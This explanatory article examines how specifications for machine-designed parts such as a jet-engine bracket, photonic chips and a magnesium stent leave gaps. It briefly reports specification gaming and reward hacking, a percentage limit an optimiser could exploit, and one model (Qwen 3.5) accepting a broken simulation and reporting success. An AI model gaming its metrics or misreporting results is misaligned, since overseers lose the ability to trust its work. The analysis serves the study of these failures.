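# Prohibited failures and operating domains in specifications for machine-designed systems

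## What a specification for a machine-designed system must say

A machine-designed system is a device, part or program that an AI system or an optimiser designed. Optimisation software has shaped metal parts for decades. By 2026 language-model agents were also writing the geometry of brackets and vehicle frames, laying out optical chips and revising medical implants such as stents. People still set the task through a specification, which here means everything they tell the AI system or optimiser: the required outcomes (what the result has to do), the prohibited failures (which failures must not happen), the operating domain (the conditions the result will work in), the permitted materials, the limits of the manufacturing process, and the ways people might misuse the result.

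No specification covers everything its writers care about. When the designer is a human engineer, the omissions often do little harm, because the engineer knows roughly what the part is for and asks when something looks odd. An optimiser works only from its inputs, and a language model applies its general engineering knowledge unevenly, so with either one an omission is more likely to lead to a flaw in the part.

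### A bracket and its specification

In 2013 General Electric (GE) published the brief for a titanium bracket on a jet engine and invited anyone to design a lighter one through GrabCAD, an online community of engineers. Human designers sent in about 700 entries. Researchers have since used the brief to test design software. *SimJEB* (Whalen, Beyene and Mueller, 2021) lists several studies that used its geometry and loads to try out topology optimisation, in which software works out where in a block to keep material. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026) turned the brief into a task for AI agents that write computer-aided design code.

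The table sorts the requirements on the contest page, GrabCAD's *GE jet engine bracket challenge*, under the six headings. The right-hand column gives examples of what the requirements do not specify.

| Part of the specification | Stated | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Required outcomes | Carry four static loads: 8,000 lb upward, 8,500 lb horizontally, 9,500 lb at 42 degrees from vertical, and a twist of 5,000 lb-in. Weigh as little as possible. | How far the bracket may flex |
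| Prohibited failures | Breaking or warping; the metal yields (deforms permanently) at 131 ksi, or 131,000 pounds per square inch | Any safety factor; fatigue, vibration, buckling |
| Operating domain | 75 °F; a perfectly rigid pin and bolts | Conditions in flight, although the bracket stays on the engine |
| Materials | The titanium alloy Ti-6Al-4V | Whether printed metal behaves like machined metal |
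| Manufacturing limits | Walls of at least 0.050 inch; a shape that fits inside the original bracket's outline | Printing direction, surface finish |
| Misuse cases | None | Lifting at other angles, or with a bolt missing |

Entrants spotted some of the gaps within days. One asked whether a stress of 130.9 ksi would be acceptable, and in effect it was. Carter, Erno and colleagues report in *The GE Aircraft Engine Bracket Challenge* that the judges ranked entries by volume and disqualified those whose highest calculated stress exceeded 131 ksi. The contest rules said the judges would consider long-term durability, but set no numerical requirement for it.

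Son and colleagues wrote a stricter brief for the same part. Their stress limit is 633 megapascals, which is the alloy's breaking strength divided by 1.5 and about 70% of GE's limit. They also capped the mass at 1 kg and the movement at the pin hole at 1 mm, and required the bracket to withstand twice the applied load without buckling.

The two briefs also give different purposes for the bracket. According to the contest page, it supports the engine's weight during handling. Carter and colleagues, who mostly worked at GE, wrote that it holds up the cowling (the engine's outer cover) during servicing. In the brief for AI agents, it connects an accessory to the engine casing and has to survive the moments after a fan blade breaks off. A designer could not tell from the list of loads alone whether to prepare for occasional careful lifts or for the violent shaking of an engine that has just lost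 a blade.

Safety engineers have a procedure for filling in the row on prohibited failures. As the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes it, they list the hazards, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, choose a safeguard, and only then write the requirement and its test. Few of these requirements can be absolute. The report's committee treats safety as risk below a level that society tolerates, so many prohibited failures take the form of a maximum rate. It also limits any claim of safety to environments similar to those the designers considered, which is why the operating domain needs its own entry. The committee also points to ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers harm caused without a malfunction, when someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way or it meets a situation beyond its abilities.

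### The design loop and its three gaps

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe how an incomplete specification turns into a bad product. They wrote about software from AI coding agents, but the scheme fits physical parts just as well. A designer starts with requirements *R* and a model *M* of the environment, proposes a design *P*, and submits it to an evaluator *E*, which may be a simulation, a set of tests or a proof checker. The designer revises *P* until

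$$E(P, R, M) = \text{pass}.$$

Only *P* changes during one run of this loop. For the bracket, *P* is the shape, and *R* contains the four loads, the outline and the stress limit. *M* is a simplified world of uniform titanium and rigid bolts. *E* is the judges' finite element analysis, a calculation that divides the shape into many small pieces and works out the stress in each.

Two more things, the intent *I* and the real world *W*, stay outside the loop. The intent is what the people responsible want of the system in use, including anything they never wrote down. Krentsel and colleagues define three gaps from these pieces.

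The **requirement gap** is the difference between *R* and *I*. It can come from omission, as with fatigue in the bracket, or from ambiguity, conflicting requirements, or a change of mind. Entrants found that GE's drawing and text gave different angles for one load, and the organisers had to revise the specification. Requirements can also be too strict. Carter and colleagues disqualified several promising brackets that extended beyond the original outline, while acknowledging that some would probably have fitted on the engine.

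The **model gap** is the difference between *M* and *W*. GE printed the ten lightest brackets that had passed the simulation and put them in a test machine. The top three showed no measurable permanent deformation, but some of the others did. Bars of titanium printed alongside them yielded at 131 ksi, exactly as the rules had assumed, so the metal's assumed strength was probably not the problem. The rigid bolts or the idealised shape are likelier suspects, though Carter and colleagues give no diagnosis. (GrabCAD counted only one failure in the pulling tests, presumably because it meant something more drastic than a slight permanent bend. A prohibited failure needs a measurable definition for just this reason.)

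The **evaluation gap** is a fault inside the loop, where *E* accepts a design that violates *R* even within *M*. For example, a finite element mesh can be too coarse to catch a stress peak at a sharp corner, even though the model's equations imply it. Carter and colleagues scrutinised results within 5% of the limit and recalculated some with a finer mesh. No verdict changed, so the mesh is a less likely explanation for the brackets that bent.

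A proof can close only the evaluation gap. If the proof system is sound, a proof establishes that *P* meets *R* in every case that *M* allows, including cases no tester would think to run. It gives no evidence that *R* matches what people want or that *M* matches the world, because it takes *R* and *M* as given. Someone could prove that the stress in a bracket never exceeds 131 ksi under GE's four loads with rigid bolts, and the bracket could still crack from vibration.

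An automated designer can widen both of the outer gaps. Search can settle on a design because it exploits something *R* or *M* omits, which is specification gaming (Krentsel and colleagues call it reward hacking). An AI designer can also make up requirements. In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026), an AI agent worked from a picture of a metal shelf bracket. It assumed the part was a household fitting, assigned it a load of 200 newtons (about 20 kg), chose a safety factor of 1.5 and limited the deflection to 2.5 mm. These guesses are reasonable, and a human engineer with only a photograph might make similar ones. But if the owner plans to fill the shelf with 40 kg of books, every later calculation starts from the wrong load, and a reviewer who checks the design against the agent's own figures will not find the error.

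### When the outer gaps close: an 8-bit adder

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify the requirement and model gaps as closed in an open, changing world. They allow exceptions where both intent and world have firm bounds, and their example is an 8-bit adder, a small circuit that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose the only thing anyone wants from it is that for every pair of inputs *x* and *y* it outputs

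$$(x + y) \bmod 256,$$

that is, the sum with any overflow past 255 wrapped round to zero. Suppose also that the relevant world consists of ideal logic gates, whose outputs are always exactly 0 or 1. Then *R* can state the intent in full and *M* can contain every possible case. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 input pairs, few enough to test them all, so even the evaluation gap closes without a proof.

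The closure covers only that one property and not, for example, timing. When a simple eight-bit adder computes 255 + 1, a carry has to pass through all eight positions before the output settles at 0. The gates in *M* are ideal and take no time, so *M* cannot represent a circuit that reads the output too early. To rule that out, *R* needs a deadline and *M* needs a delay for each gate. Real delays depend on temperature, supply voltage and small differences between manufactured chips. These are empirical matters, and the model can be wrong about any of them.

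Requirements on heat and power reopen the gaps in the same way. Someone has to state how hot the surroundings may get and how much power the circuit may draw, and model the neighbouring components that warm it. Krentsel and colleagues also list fault behaviour and, for chips in general, side channels, where an attacker learns secret data from a circuit's power use or timing. The original result about the 65,536 sums still holds, but the gaps were closed largely by assuming that nobody wanted anything else from the circuit, which is rarely true once it goes into a product.

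### Valid designs and working designs

Even a complete specification is only useful if the designer can meet it. The most direct evidence as of late 2026 comes from *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 combinations of AI model and agent software on 26 tasks in photonics, the design of chips that guide, split or filter light. In 16 tasks, the agent received a functional specification and had to find its own solution. In the other 10, it tried to rebuild a device from a published paper. Agents could test a limited number of drafts on a simulator before an independent evaluator graded the final submission.

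In the benchmark, a design is *valid* if it runs and satisfies every constraint on what may be built. It *passes* if it is valid and also reaches at least 95% of each performance target. The simplest task, for example, is to design a waveguide that carries light around a right-angled bend. To be valid, its outline must have between 12 and 2,000 corners, never cross itself, stay inside a fixed area and meet the ports at both ends. The waveguide must also transmit more than zero and no more than 100% of the light. A bend that lost nine-tenths of the light could therefore be valid, but it would not pass, because the performance target is 96% transmission.

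In larger tasks, the validity rules also include physical limits. In one circuit, each heater may use at most 50 milliwatts, and temperatures must stay between 284.5 and 340 kelvin. In the bracket table's terms, the validity rules cover the materials, manufacturing limits and some of the prohibited failures, and the targets cover most of the required outcomes.

GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol tied for the best pass rate, 19.2% (5 of 26 tasks). Each passed only two of the 16 open-ended tasks, although GPT-6 Astra produced valid designs for all 16, Opus 5.5 for 15 and GPT-6.1 Sol for 14. The strongest agents can therefore now follow a long list of explicit constraints. Weaker configurations had trouble following the rules, and about 40% of the open-ended submissions across all 11 configurations were invalid. GPT-6 Astra's drafts drew error reports on 148 trial runs, but none of those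 errors decided a final result. It failed mostly because its devices did not perform well enough.

These figures may somewhat understate the agents' abilities. The experts showed that the open-ended tasks were solvable by building a reference design that met the validity rules, but it did not have to hit the targets, so some targets may be very hard. Most configurations also had only one attempt per task. GLM 5.3 Flash, one of the weakest models, improved a little with twice the time and 50% more trial runs, going from three valid designs out of 16 to six.

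Results for mechanical parts are similar, though the models tested were older. Son and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and two others on 50 briefs of the same kind as the bracket. None of the 400 first attempts met all of its requirements. After a much longer run, with up to ten attempts and detailed reports on what had failed, GPT-5.5 met every requirement in 9 of the 50 briefs. In about three of those nine, the structure was already mostly sound, and the decisive repair was to label quantities such as mass so that the checking program could find them. An evaluator can reject a good design as well as accept a bad one, so a pass rate reflects both kinds of error as well as the designer's ability.

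Passing also doesn't guarantee that a device will do what people want in the real world. Momeni and colleagues graded everything by simulation, and they caution that a design that passes may be hard to fabricate or may behave differently in an experiment. GE's finalists had all passed their simulation before some of them bent in the test machine.

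## An example: a language model redesigns a magnesium stent

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra redesign a stent, an implant that holds a blood vessel open. One of the model's designs later went through a much fuller simulation than the one used to optimise it, so the study shows unusually directly what a specification for a real part leaves out.

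The researchers wanted to know whether a general-purpose language model could handle a design problem in which each simulation takes hours, the design has more than a thousand adjustable values, and a better design needs new proportions as well as a smoother surface. They were testing a design method, not trying to make a stent for patients. They started from a research design rather than a commercial one, and most of the omissions in their specification were simplifications they listed.

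### The stent and its limits

This stent has five rings of zigzag struts joined by eight short links, all cut from one magnesium-alloy tube 16 mm across. To reach the narrowed vessel, it must be crimped, or squeezed, to about 10 mm around a deflated balloon. Inflating the balloon opens the stent to about 23 mm, and the stent springs back slightly (its recoil) when the balloon deflates. Most of the bending happens in the 60 crowns, the U-shaped bends of the zigzag. Magnesium is used because it dissolves in the body over time, but its alloys stretch much less before breaking than the metals in permanent stents. Whether the stent survives being put in place therefore depends largely on the strain in the crowns.

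The objective was to lower that strain. For each crown *i*, a scoring program finds the five most strained elements of the finite element mesh and averages their permanent strain to get *s*ᵢ. The score is the 90th percentile of the 60 averages:

$$Q = P_{90}(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_{60}).$$

A lower *Q* is better, and six crowns have values above it. Starostina and colleagues chose a percentile because a single peak value depends heavily on the mesh and on three artificial supports that keep the simulated stent from sliding.

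| Requirement | Limit | Original stent | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: crown strain *Q* | As low as possible | 0.1604 | 0.1085 |
| Lumen (inner diameter after recoil) | At least 21.249 mm | 21.259 mm | 21.252 mm |
| Shortening (length as cut minus length after recoil) | At most 1.3605 mm | 1.3305 mm | 1.2015 mm |
| Metal volume | At most 229.19 mm³ | 229.19 mm³ | 228.55 mm³ |
| Length as cut | At most 41 mm | 38.74 mm | 39.13 mm |
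| Build rules (main ones) | Crown tips at least 0.57 mm wide; straight part of each leg at least 0.2 mm; facing unlinked crown tips at least 0.5 mm apart | Met | Met |

The limits on lumen and shortening are the original stent's values plus a small tolerance for numerical noise. Starostina and colleagues describe all the limits as engineering choices rather than clinical criteria. Of the six headings used for the jet-engine bracket, this specification covers outcomes and geometry in detail but has little under the other four. Its operating domain is a single expansion by a rigid cylinder, and it contains no misuse cases.

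### Fifteen simulations

GPT-6 Astra wrote short files that set up to about 1,650 values. Some applied to the whole stent, such as the strut width. Most applied to individual crowns, each of which could have its own width and position and up to six smooth bumps on its edges. The bumps account for about 1,440 of the values. Software turned each file into a solid model, checked it against the build rules and simulated the expansion in about two hours. The agent then received the strain in every crown and could analyse the full results with its own code. It had 15 simulations, including one of the original stent, and could submit up to three designs at a time.

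With that budget, the agent lowered *Q* by 32%, for about $19 in model calls. Three quarters of the gain came from the first round, in which the agent tried three ideas side by side. Longer legs between the crowns lowered *Q* by 15% but left the lumen too narrow. Less tapered crown tips with shorter legs made *Q* worse. Reshaping the crowns' edges, mainly by adding metal at the tips and removing it from the shoulders, lowered *Q* by 24%, but that design shortened by 1.44 mm, which exceeded the agent's limit. In later rounds, the agent combined the reshaped edges with longer legs and ended with a design that met every limit.

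The search was somewhat smaller than the figure of 1,650 values suggests, because most of the designs repeated only two or three crown shapes around the stent and could be described in 27 to 40 values. The agent chose that structure itself, though, whereas a conventional optimiser would have needed a person to choose it. The 32% gain is far larger than the noise. When the researchers rebuilt and remeshed the best design, it scored 0.1088 instead of 0.1085. It is unknown how much the result varies between runs, since only GPT-6 Astra worked on the stent, in one series of pilot sessions and one clean run.

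The best design is close to two of its limits. Its volume is within 0.3% of the maximum, and its lumen is 0.003 mm above the minimum. The lumen is 0.007 mm narrower than the original, so the search used about two thirds of the 0.01 mm tolerance meant to absorb noise. That difference is too small to matter in an artery, but an optimiser will use up a tolerance like any other slack, so it's risky to set a generous one on the assumption that designs will stay in the middle.

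The researchers also tested whether the agent used the simulation results. They replayed the run and swapped the strain figures between similar crowns, so that the numbers looked plausible but were assigned to the wrong crowns. With the swapped figures, the agent made 18 predictions after the first round about which crowns would be most strained. Fourteen matched the five worst crowns in the false results, and one matched the five worst in the real results. When the agent was given the real results, 12 of 18 predictions were right. The test was small, with two continuations for each version, but it suggests that the agent relies on the evaluator's results even when they are wrong.

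A related test removed the physics from the prompt and left only numbers with neutral names. The language model then moved a link away from a crown next to one of the artificial supports. The support, which no real stent has, caused part of the strain there. The change did not improve *Q* and increased the shortening by 66%. When the physical description was restored, the language model proposed a sensible change to the struts instead, so general engineering knowledge seems to have kept it from designing around this particular flaw in the simulation.

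### The comparison with Tosca

Tosca is an industrial program that improves a part by moving the surface points of its simulation mesh in small steps. It started from the same original stent and was also given 15 simulations. It lowered *Q* by 10% at its third simulation and then stopped improving. The reduction counted only because of the tolerance on shortening.

Tosca was set to minimize the peak stress on the surfaces it could move. The set-up held small patches around the links and supports fixed and excluded them from this target. The target stress fell by 39% before the run stalled, but strain built up in the fixed patches. The worst element reached a strain of 0.47, about 2.7 times the highest strain in the material data. The material model holds stress constant beyond the end of those data, so further strain would not have raised the calculated stress even if the target had included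 the patches.

Tosca did much better when it started from a simple redesign that GPT-6 Astra had proposed in a single call. It lowered *Q* by a further 14%, ending 20% below the original stent. Tosca seems to refine a sound design well but could not change proportions such as leg length. The comparison favours the agent in some respects, because the agent had the actual score and limits, whereas Tosca used a stand-in target and its only constraint was to hold the volume constant. Starostina and colleagues tried two set-ups closer to their score, without success, and accept that an expert user might get better results from Tosca.

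They also ran Tosca on its bundled example, a plate with a hole, and found an evaluation gap. Tosca's best design had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals on Tosca's coarse mesh but 109.4 on a finer one, because the program had built a sharp step in the edge of the hole that the coarse mesh could not resolve. The coarse mesh also made the language models' designs look 4 to 10% better than they were.

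### How a longer stent can pass a percentage limit

A stent usually gets shorter as it widens, and a doctor needs to know by how much in order to cover the diseased part of the vessel. The natural way to express this is a percentage. In the United States, the FDA's *Non-Clinical Engineering Tests and Recommended Labeling for Intravascular Stents* (2010) recommends reporting

$$\text{percent foreshortening} = 100 \times \frac{\text{change in length}}{\text{loaded length}},$$

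where the loaded length is the length of the crimped stent on its catheter. That works well for describing a finished product, since it lets doctors compare stents of different lengths. As a limit on an optimiser that can change the length, it has a loophole.

The original stent is 38.74 mm long as cut and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.43%. Suppose the specification had set the maximum shortening at 3.43% of the length as cut, because the simulation leaves out crimping. A designer could stretch the links until the stent was 41 mm long. The crowns would pull in by the same 1.33 mm, but the percentage would drop to 3.25%. The longer stent could shorten by 1.41 mm, more than the original, and still pass.

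GPT-6 Astra lengthened the stent in two of the three early single-call proposals in which the part was identified as a stent. The study does not establish that it did so to lower the percentage, but an optimiser can exploit this loophole without intending to. Starostina and colleagues closed it by stating the limit in millimetres. They also set every other limit as an absolute value or the starting design's own value, never as a ratio whose denominator the designer controls.

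An absolute limit would also have a loophole if the designer could remove rings. A stent with fewer rings would probably shorten by fewer millimetres because it was shorter to begin with, and it would cover less of the vessel. The specification sets no minimum length, but it prevents this by fixing the number of rings at five.

The shortening was also hard to measure precisely. When the researchers rebuilt designs with a change too small to matter, the shortening varied by about 0.06 mm, twice the tolerance they had allowed, and one rebuilt design went from meeting the limit to breaking it. They therefore allowed a further 0.17 mm when comparing methods, but still reported whether each design met the tighter limit. The agent's best design met both limits.

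People wrote the simulation set-up and the scoring program, and the agent could change neither. A side experiment in which the researchers asked six language models to set up a simple simulation of a stretched bar suggests why that matters. Five of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, produced a working study in most of their sessions. The weakest, Qwen 3.5, did so in one of nine. In three others, it accepted a simulation that ran but measured something else (in one case the pulling force was zero) and reported success.

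### A check in a fuller model

The simulation used for the optimisation covers only expansion and recoil. Dirk Steglich, who supplied the original stent, had developed a fuller model with Jacques Besson that also includes crimping, the reversal of load between crimping and expansion, and the gradual growth of tiny voids in the metal. Steglich used the fuller model to simulate the original stent and one of the agent's designs. Simulating the agent's design took 39 hours, compared with about two hours for a run of the simpler model.

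This check used a design from the earlier pilot sessions, not the one with the 32% gain. The pilot design's *Q* was 25% lower than the original's. Nobody has reported running the 32% design in the fuller model.

After crimping and expansion, the pilot design's crown strain was 14% lower than the original's by the same percentile measure, a little over half of the predicted reduction. Crimping may explain the shortfall, but the fuller model also used a different magnesium alloy, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the cause. The worst spot improved more, with 63% less damage at full expansion. Its porosity, the share of its volume taken up by voids, was 1.2%, compared with 3.4% in the original.

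That is a real improvement in the model, but it does not make the stent safe. The voids begin to merge, and the metal begins to fail, at a porosity of about 0.3%. The original stent reached that porosity when it had opened to 15.2 mm and the pilot design at 16.1 mm, both well below the roughly 23 mm at which the stent is meant to work. Steglich had picked an alloy that accumulates damage quickly, and another alloy might do better.

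Some quantities outside the objective got worse. By full expansion, 8.6% of the pilot design's metal had passed the damage threshold, against 7.0% of the original's. This follows fairly directly from the definition of *Q*, whose crown strains draw on only 300 of roughly 37,000 elements. A design can therefore score better by spreading strain from the worst spots into metal that doesn't affect the score. This could well be a good trade for a stent, since a crack at one badly damaged spot may matter more than mild damage in many places. But the specification didn't set how much additional mild damage to accept in exchange for less damage at the worst spots.

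The pilot design also needed about 16% more force to crimp, and its facing crown tips touched when fully crimped. This may be because the added bumps extend the crowns towards the neighbouring ring. The build rules keep facing tips 0.5 mm apart, but only in the stent as cut, before crimping. The optimisation model had no crimping step, so the agent could not see either problem in its results.

A theorem in alignment theory predicts losses of this kind in attributes that an objective omits. The stent illustrates this only weakly, because damage at the worst spot was also missing from the objective and improved a great deal. The search can improve omitted quantities that move together with the objective, but finding out which ones improve takes a fuller model or a physical test.

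### What the optimisation model left out

Besides crimping, load reversals and damage, the optimisation model omitted the blood vessel, the folding of the balloon and manufacturing tolerances. With no artery pressing on it, the simulated stent springs back freely. A design can therefore meet the limit on lumen by opening wide enough, even if it would not stay open under load. The FDA asks manufacturers to measure radial strength, the outside pressure at which a stent permanently deforms, but the study's specification has no such requirement. The last corrections to the 32% design were mostly bumps of 0.01 to 0.02 mm, which may be finer than a laser cutter can reliably reproduce. However, those corrections contributed almost nothing to the score.

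The objective, limits and simulation all leave out fatigue and corrosion, and the technical appendices don't add them. Fatigue appears only in GPT-6 Astra's closing note, in a warning that the results are "not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation". These are large omissions because the metal is supposed to dissolve while the artery flexes it with every heartbeat. Liu, Yang and Chen (2023), in *Development and Future Trends of Protective Strategies for Magnesium Alloy Vascular Stents*, report that magnesium corrodes faster under repeated loading, and that stents tend to break first where crimping and expansion have left high stress.

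Corrosion could shift the comparison in either direction. Lower strain should help, because *Plastic strains during stent deployment have a critical influence* found in experiments that the permanent strain from expansion strongly affects how a magnesium stent later corrodes. Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier stent, optimised by conventional means, that corroded less than a standard design over 14 days in a test solution. But the pilot design's struts are 0.78 mm wide instead of 0.96 mm, and a thinner strut has less metal to lose before it fails.

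All the limits in the stent study apply to the stent as cut or just after the balloon deflates. A full specification would also have to cover the period when the stent degrades. The FDA recommends testing a stent's durability over the equivalent of ten years, but it wrote that advice mainly for permanent implants and calls for additional tests on biodegradable ones. According to Liu and colleagues, about 95% of a magnesium stent is gone within 12 months, while an artery needs roughly 6 to 12 months to heal. The specification would need to state how much support the stent must still give each month until the artery no longer needs it.

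## Whether a specification can be complete, and what a proof shows

The fuller simulation of the stent revealed the extra crimping force, and a fatigue test might well reveal something else. After each discovery, someone can add a requirement to the specification and run the search again. Philosophers, lawyers and software engineers have long asked whether this process can ever finish, and many of them think it can't for anything people use in the open world. Their arguments vary in strength, though, and several allow that proofs can still be quite useful.

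### The arguments against completeness

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, named this the qualification problem. *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) discusses a puzzle in which travellers have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. A program that solves it needs a rule such as "if people get into a boat and it is propelled to the other bank, they end up on the other bank". The rule is false if the boat leaks or has no oars. Adding those exceptions doesn't fix the rule, because a critic can always think of another. People want to be able to state that the boat will work unless something prevents it, without listing in advance everything that might.

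McCarthy's proposed remedy was circumscription, a rule for jumping to the conclusion that the things one knows how to generate are all the things there are. He presented the result as only a conjecture. A new premise can overturn it, which never happens to a conclusion in ordinary deduction. Once someone mentions the leak, for example, it no longer follows that the travellers get across. Engineers make the same kind of conjecture when they treat the load cases in a brief as all the load cases that matter. Every stress calculation in the jet-engine bracket contest relied on this assumption, which such calculations cannot confirm.

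In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith applied the point to proofs. He begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. The people assessing the threat discounted the warning, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. Smith argued that proving the station's software correct would probably not have exposed the problem, because the designers' model of the world did not include moonrise.

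His smaller example is a program that factors numbers. The specification requires *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. A program that returns 1 and 14 for the input 14 meets this specification, and someone could prove this. If the specification rules out 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. If it also rules out negative numbers, no program can meet it for a prime such as 7. Smith wanted computer scientists to stop calling such proofs "correctness" and call them "relative consistency", because they show only that two formal descriptions agree.

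A specification can also be too strict and too loose at once. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 °C, draw at most 200 watts and cost less than $100 to make. The buyer would still object to a refrigerator that met these terms but weighed more than a ton or flung projectiles across the room when the door opened. A good refrigerator, however, would breach the contract if a customer put a running toaster inside. To prevent that, the contract would have to describe proper use, and that description would also need exceptions.

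Lawyers and economists have studied gaps like these for decades. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward function of an AI system with a contract. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Some gaps are oversights. Others exist because drafting costs money or because a court could not verify the condition. The parties may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then. Adding a precise term can also make a contract worse. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get less of the creative problem-solving that is hard to measure.

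Contracts work despite their gaps because law, custom and the fear of losing the job supply the missing terms. A human mover hired only to carry boxes across a room would walk round a vase in the way, whereas a robot rewarded only for moving the boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need some way to consult such norms. They don't think anyone could write the norms into the system, because the right action depends on the circumstances. Even breaking the vase might be right if the boxes held medical equipment that patients urgently needed. A language model's engineering knowledge may supply a few of the missing terms for a machine-designed part. In the stent study, that knowledge seems to have kept GPT-6 Astra from designing around an artificial support. But nobody can yet count on a model to supply them every time.

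Krentsel and colleagues add that part of the intent is tacit. People can often judge a concrete result more easily than they can state the rule they are applying, and they form some of their wishes only after seeing the product. A manager may not realise that refunds need human approval until an AI agent has paid out its first four-figure refund. Replacing written requirements with a program trained on people's past judgements doesn't fully solve this, because two such programs can match every recorded judgement and still give different answers in the next case, and the records don't show which is right.

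These are mostly arguments by example. Together they make a good case that nobody can certify an open-ended specification as complete, but they don't show that any particular specification has a gap that matters. The description of an ordinary bolt is also incomplete, and bolts mostly work because people have long used similar ones in similar places, a history that an unusual design lacks.

### Zave and Jackson's scheme, and a landing in Warsaw

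In the 1990s the software engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out where unstated assumptions enter the argument that a system will do its job. They first separated the machine from its environment. Jackson (1997) explains in *The meaning of requirements* that a requirement is a condition on the environment, such as "the aircraft stops before the end of the runway". The machine can affect that condition only through its sensors and actuators. Zave and Jackson therefore use "specification" narrowly, to mean a description of the machine's behaviour that an implementer could build from without knowing anything else about the world.

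Something has to connect the two, and this is domain knowledge: facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. With *K* for the domain knowledge, *S* for the specification in the narrow sense and *R* for the requirement, the designers need to show that

$$K, S \vdash R,$$

that is, that *R* follows logically from *K* and *S* together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson validation formula. *K* plays the same part as the environment model in the design loop. If *K* is false, the deduction is still valid, but it no longer gives any reason to expect *R*.

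A well-known accident fits the formula closely. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320, flight 2904, landed in a thunderstorm at Warsaw, ran off the end of the runway and went over an earth bank. Two people died. An A320 slows down partly with ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway, and partly with thrust reversers on the engines. Both are dangerous in flight, so the software kept them locked until it had evidence of a landing. For the spoilers, the evidence was weight on both main landing legs or wheels turning faster than 72 knots. Slightly simplified, the argument for the spoilers was:

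- ***R*:** the spoilers can deploy exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.
- ***S*:** the software unlocks the spoilers exactly when both legs carry weight or the wheels are turning fast.
- ***K*:** both legs carry weight or the wheels are turning fast exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.

*R* follows from *K* and *S* in one step. At Warsaw, *K* was false for about nine seconds. The crew expected a crosswind and had banked slightly, so the right wheels touched down first and the left leg carried no weight. The wheels already on the ground slid over the water without spinning up. The aircraft was therefore on the runway, but neither condition in *S* was true. The reversers needed weight on both legs, so they stayed locked too, and the wheel brakes took hold about four seconds after the spoilers and reversers did. The software had done what *S* required throughout. (It wasn't the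 only cause. The aircraft also had a tailwind, and it landed fast and a long way down the runway.)

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin later rewrote the flight manual's description of the A320's brakes as formal diagrams, which helped to identify ambiguities and omissions in it. Formal notation is good at exposing such faults because they are in the text. It can't show whether the text is right about a wet runway, but it can force someone to write *K* on a separate line, where a tyre engineer or a test pilot can see it and object.

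### Young's impossibility claim

Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, has tried to turn the general pessimism into a theorem. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, treats harm as a ground truth *O* that sorts situations into harmful and harmless. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about whether a randomly chosen situation is harmful. If *X* is the information in the specification, the mutual information *I*(*O*; *X*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem states that for any specification to which harm is external,

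$$I(O;X) < H(O).$$

By definition, *I*(*O*; *X*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *X*), where the last term is the uncertainty about *O* that remains once one knows the specification. So the strict inequality holds exactly when *H*(*O* | *X*) is greater than zero, which means that the specification doesn't determine harm in at least some situations. Young needs to prove this but instead assumes it. The proof sketch starts from the claim that because *O* is external to the system, "it contains information not present in" the specification, which is the conclusion in different words.

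The assumption doesn't follow from externality either. A coin toss is external to a notebook, but if someone writes down the outcome, the notebook's contents completely determine what the outcome was. People's wish for correct sums is external to the specification of an 8-bit adder, but a table of 65,536 sums still captures it.

Young has a better argument in the ambiguity of the word "harm". If *P*(*m*) is the share of people who understand the word in sense *m*, its "semantic entropy" is

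$$-\sum_m P(m)\log P(m).$$

When half of them include emotional distress and half don't, this comes to one bit. A specification can choose one of the two senses, but it can't match both. This seems right for harm in general but has less force for a bracket, since almost everyone agrees that a bracket shouldn't snap. Young accepts this and describes the gap in structural engineering as small and measurable. That is a little generous, because GE's brief set no fatigue requirement, although nobody wanted a bracket that cracked. A later abstract, Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, makes the claim for concepts that are both external and ambiguous, which is closer to what the argument supports.

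The paper also proposes *I*(*O*; *X*)/*H*(*O*) as a measure of how safe a system is, and suggests that regulators scrutinise systems with low scores. The measure would be a poor guide to safety. Swapping the labels doesn't change mutual information, so a specification that labelled every harmful situation safe and every safe one harmful would get a perfect score of 1. The measure also doesn't account for severity. If one situation in ten involved a minor harm and one in a million a catastrophe, a specification that recognised every minor harm but labelled every catastrophe safe would score above 0.9999.

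*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much information a reward function must carry about people's true preferences for an agent that optimises it to reach a given level of safety. The bound depends partly on how reliably an agent with full knowledge of its environment could bring about each outcome. A safe reward function may therefore need too many bits to specify in practice.

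The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing that one outcome is terrible gives no information about any other. But engineering failures fall into large groups that are bad for the same reason. A bracket that breaks is bad whatever its shape, and a single sentence covers all of those cases. Specifying a bracket therefore probably takes far fewer bits than the theorem suggests, though the theorem may be a reason for caution with an agent that has a wide choice of actions in an open environment.

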